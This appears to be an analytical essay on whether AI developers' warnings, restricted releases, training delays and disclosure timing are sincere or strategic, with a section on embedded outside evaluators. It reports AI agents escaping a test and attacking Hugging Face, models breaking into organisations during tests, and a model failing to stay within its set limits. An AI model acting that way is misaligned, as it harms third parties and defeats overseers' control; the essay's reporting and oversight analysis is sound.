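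OpenAI has since changed its view of the episode. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's explanation that it once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and so treated early systems with disproportionate caution. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. In OpenAI's account, the decision was an honest mistake, but the company now releases models faster and has its own reasons to describe its past caution as excessive.

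### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a similar announcement in April 2026. It said that Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in a wide range of software, including operating systems and browsers. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it limited access to vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

Outsiders could read Anthropic's examples of flaws that the software's makers had missed, but they couldn't see how many other attempts had failed, whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve everyone, or what it hoped to gain from the publicity. Olson called the evidence unsettling but admitted that, without any insight into the model, it was hard to judge how far the warnings were scaremongering.

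Unlike in 2019, other organisations soon had evidence of their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model on a simulated 32-step network attack, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished such an attack in the institute's tests, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites Mozilla, which used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Anthropic's previous model.

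Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. But if the true rate is 30%, an attacker who can try ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, so the uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion that the model was dangerous.

These results make it very unlikely that Anthropic had a weak model and was pretending otherwise. They are much weaker evidence of whether a developer with a powerful model is sincere or strategic, since either kind would welcome an outside test that it expected to confirm its claims.

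### A protective reason to stage a release

*The Oracle's Gambit* shows what a sincere developer might have been trying to achieve. It models a race between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a repair, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack. Each step has some chance of success every week. Even after the defender ships a repair, users take about nine weeks to install it, and an attacker can study the repair to work out where the flaw was.

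The table shows the average time each side would take with a single flaw, calculated from the paper's estimated success rates. It excludes attacks copied from repairs. "Old model" means Claude Opus 4.6.

| Who has which model | Attack ready after | Repair shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have the old model | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
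| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the new model to everyone speeds up both sides, but the attacker gains more because it has fewer steps to complete. The defender ships first only if it gets the model early. Withholding the model from everyone doesn't help either, because the attacker keeps its original lead. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best policy is to give defenders about 168 days of exclusive access, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with a public release.

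The 168-day figure is much less certain than the argument behind it. Nobody has measured the weekly success rates, so the researchers had a language model estimate them from test results while playing five kinds of security expert. They also had no public data on what delay costs a developer. The recommended period falls to 84 days if there is one flaw to repair instead of two. Early access for defenders was the best option in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the success rates, so this result is fairly robust within the model.

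The paper can't show that Anthropic was sincere, because it assumes that the developer cares about the defender's losses. It also leaves out publicity. A developer that gained customers or investors from a restricted release would lose less by delaying and might delay longer for that reason alone.

Under the model, a developer that wanted to protect people would choose partners whose software many others depend on, give them time to repair it, and widen access once users had installed the repairs. One that mainly wanted attention would favor famous partners and have little reason to track repairs. Mozilla's fixes fit a protective motive, but a developer seeking attention would welcome them too. A dated count of repairs across all partners would be better evidence than a single well-known success.

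### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" danger level for cyberattacks in the company's own safety framework. On 1 September it declared that the model had reached that level, and on 3 September it began a limited rollout.

OpenAI risked little embarrassment with its August statement, because a claim that a danger can't be ruled out is almost impossible to refute. The September declaration was more definite, but outsiders still couldn't see what the tests had shown in the 25 days between the two, or when OpenAI had settled on its launch date.

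An alarming label announced two days before a launch could come from a sincere developer that warned people early, finished its tests and released the model once the safeguards were ready. It could also come from a strategic developer that wanted its product to sound powerful. Dated records of the tests and safeguards would help to distinguish the two. If OpenAI had fixed the launch date and prepared the label before the deciding tests, the label would look like part of the launch plan.

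The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that, according to a Reuters source, OpenAI told investors that growth had sped up after the launch, with annualised revenue of $50 billion. Sales can't settle the question, because customers may simply have liked the model.

Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. Abandoning the launch was probably expensive, because OpenAI was seeking money from investors and its closest competitor was about to go public.

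Even so, a developer that cared only about profit might have shelved the model too, because customers don't want software that does things they never asked for. The news came out through a press report, which is weak evidence against a staged precaution, since a developer looking for credit would normally announce it itself. OpenAI's sales forecasts from before the tests would show more clearly what it thought it was giving up.

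### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human intentions. No security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it for research into stronger ones.

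Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. But how much Anthropic gave up by waiting depends on things that only insiders can see. If the computers or training data wouldn't have been ready until January anyway, it lost nothing. If it used the spare computing time to serve paying customers, it made up part of the loss. And since no incident prompted the decision, outsiders have no event to check the stated reason against.

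The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. On the day of the announcement, the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The Paypers values the stake of Amodei and his six co-founders at about $150 billion at the offer price of $83, so the day's rise added roughly $26 billion to their wealth on paper.

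One day's trading can't show that Anthropic sacrificed nothing, because it can't isolate the effect of one announcement. These shares moved a great deal anyway. On their first day they fell 13%, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close. Investors may also have rewarded a sincere precaution, perhaps because they thought it made a disaster less likely. A sincere developer would have received the same reward as a strategic one, so the reward shows only that a strategic developer could have had a motive.

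The coming months may provide better evidence. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. A developer that had delayed for show would have little reason to wait longer once attention had faded, particularly if a competitor had released something better.

### The time between an incident and its disclosure

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that those tests dated back to April.

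OpenAI identified its role about a week after the incident, and Anthropic disclosed the earliest of its breaches up to four months after it happened. Comparing these delays is unfair to both companies, because each delay combines the time taken to notice an incident with the time taken to publish it. A 105-day gap could mean that a company has a monitoring problem and took 100 days to notice the incident and 5 to publish it, or that it noticed within 5 days and chose to wait another 100 before announcing it.

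Slow detection can be the developer's fault, since a developer can avoid bad news by not looking for it, as with the brief search for dangerous abilities. But slow detection calls for a different remedy. OpenAI also had less control over its timing because the victim had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own part in it.

The date of Anthropic's disclosure is equally consistent with two explanations. A sincere developer might have searched its own records after hearing what had happened to OpenAI, found the breaches and reported them. A strategic developer that already knew about the breaches might have waited until a competitor's larger scandal made admitting to its own less damaging. Knowing when somebody at Anthropic first recognised the breaches would distinguish between these explanations.

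### Warnings near a share offering

Anthropic's offering also drew attention to the timing of warnings. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion from the offering and related private sales. In April, Olson had already connected the Mythos announcement to the planned offering. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. A few days later, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. The shares began trading on 19 November.

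A strategic developer would issue a warning shortly before an offering, but warnings would often fall then by chance too. Suppose a developer issues six serious warnings a year, on dates unrelated to money. The chance that at least one falls in the eight weeks before an offering is 60%. If a strategic developer would always issue one in that period, an outsider who was initially 20% sure that the developer was strategic should be only 29% sure after seeing the warning.

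Even that overstates the evidence, because critics can choose the event after seeing the warning. A company that raises money several times a year, while legislatures debate its products, is nearly always within a few weeks of such an event. The warning and the event may also share a cause. When a developer's models improve quickly, they become both more dangerous and more valuable, so real warnings and large offerings should tend to arrive together.

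The outcome of the offering does not help much either. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. Their estimates fell to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and again after a drop in technology shares in November. If the warnings were meant to raise the price, other factors outweighed any effect they had.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives to prospective investors, also lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Tangermann (2026) calls striking in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. But US law penalises companies that leave serious risks out of a prospectus, so sincere and strategic developers would both have included this warning.

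A warning that a company finished drafting months earlier but left unpublished until an offering approached would be much stronger evidence that the company timed it to the offering. So would a clear rise in the number of warnings before several offerings, compared with periods when the same company had no offering planned and its models were improving just as fast.

### The dispute over motives

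The suspicion that AI developers profit from frightening people comes in several versions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used the phrase "fear-based marketing", although Olson's column lists him among those who practise it. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that an expensive technology with an unproven business model needs to look powerful, and that nothing looks more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anybody intends them to be.

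Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks the industry's warnings of extinction are meant to distract. In 2023, when European politicians were negotiating rules on discrimination and deepfakes, some technology executives called for a pause in AI development, citing the danger to civilisation. None of them paused. European officials then adopted the language of extinction and, a few months later, pushed to weaken the rules. The order of events is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the executives planned this outcome, and Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement is unlikely. Their failure to pause is also poor evidence that they were insincere, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race, a company may prefer that everybody slow down and still race if the others do.

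Other critics suspect that large developers want rules that only they can afford. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes this charge about outside audits. It adds that Amodei's September essay doesn't mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more. The liability argument is a good kind of argument because it compares what the developer proposed with something it could have proposed that would have cost it more.

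However, some of Amodei's later proposals would burden Anthropic. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a Hot Air article hostile to him, says they would let the government block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. Such a power would most restrict the companies with the most advanced models. Hot Air objects that organisations with close ties to Anthropic would carry out the assessments. Whether the proposals favour Anthropic overall therefore depends on who holds the power and where the law sets the thresholds.

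Alexander replied to the critics in October 2026, arguing that experts without ties to AI companies are just as worried as those with them. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger, and other researchers gave up valuable shares when they left OpenAI or Anthropic to do the same. Yann LeCun, who is as eminent as Hinton, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

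Alexander also shows that the warnings began before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In a 2017 interview, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried that developers racing each other would neglect safety and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

This is strong evidence that the fears are sincere. People who voiced them in 2013 were not trying to raise the price of shares that would go on sale in 2026, and academics gain little from Anthropic's valuation. The evidence on former employees is weaker than Alexander suggests, because he names people who left and raised the alarm but doesn't count those who left and said nothing. Still, the dates make it very hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to sell a product.

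The reply doesn't refute Serazio's argument, because a sincere warning can still work as advertising. It is also about AI in general, whereas the disputed announcements are about particular models. Amodei's 2013 statements can't show whether Mythos Preview needed a restricted release in 2026, how many tests Anthropic ran before choosing its examples, or why it announced a delay on 30 November rather than a month earlier. A sincere believer also makes such choices, and may feel more entitled than a cynic to pick the most alarming result because they believe the public needs to hear it.

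Both sides may be right, since the developers' leaders probably believe that AI is dangerous and their companies still have reasons to be selective about tests, precautions and timing. Records from inside the companies might reveal those choices, but further argument about what Amodei believes won't.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops at AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as the first step of a wider plan and says that Anthropic has begun. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of evaluator.

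| Level | Access | Can publish without Anthropic's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio | Narrow reviews | No |
| Middle | More information | Yes |
| Highest, so far only METR | Close to an employee's | Yes, apart from limited redactions |

An evaluator at the highest level could in principle expose most of the hidden choices in these cases. A log of test runs would show how many attempts it took to produce a published example. Internal incident reports would show when someone first noticed a breach, and computing schedules would show whether a six-week delay left any computers idle. None of these records would prove a motive, but they would rule out some explanations that now fit the public facts equally well.

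CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of material from METR's publications, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, so readers can allow for what is missing.

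A report METR published three weeks later shows how much evidence a developer can still withhold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that, for this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

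The stated reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But a developer that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, which makes METR's independence important. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall. Such ties don't show that METR has biased a finding, and it did disclose redactions that Anthropic might have preferred to leave unmentioned. But Anthropic still chose its assessor, which is one of the practices that researchers changed in the trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

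The small number of evaluators is a more practical weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. They would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and some things would go unreviewed. A developer that knew where the evaluators were looking could also make its hidden choices elsewhere. If METR picked a few decisions at random and the evaluators traced each one from the first test to the announcement, they might learn more than by trying to read everything.

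Nearly all of this still depends on the developers' consent. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators, testing, and risk assessments before a company trains a new model or uses it internally. He also wants a requirement that serious incidents be made public. These were still proposals at the end of November, when Lotz noted that states had led on AI regulation and that Washington was still arguing over whether federal law should override them. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

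A legal duty to grant access would change what outsiders can infer from it. While access is voluntary, a developer with awkward records can refuse it or offer a lower level, so the companies that grant it may be the ones with the least to hide. If the law required every developer to give the same access, evaluators could compare how different developers chose their tests and dates. A deadline for reporting incidents, counted from the day anybody in the company first noticed, would also remove much of the freedom to time a disclosure, provided evaluators could check that date.
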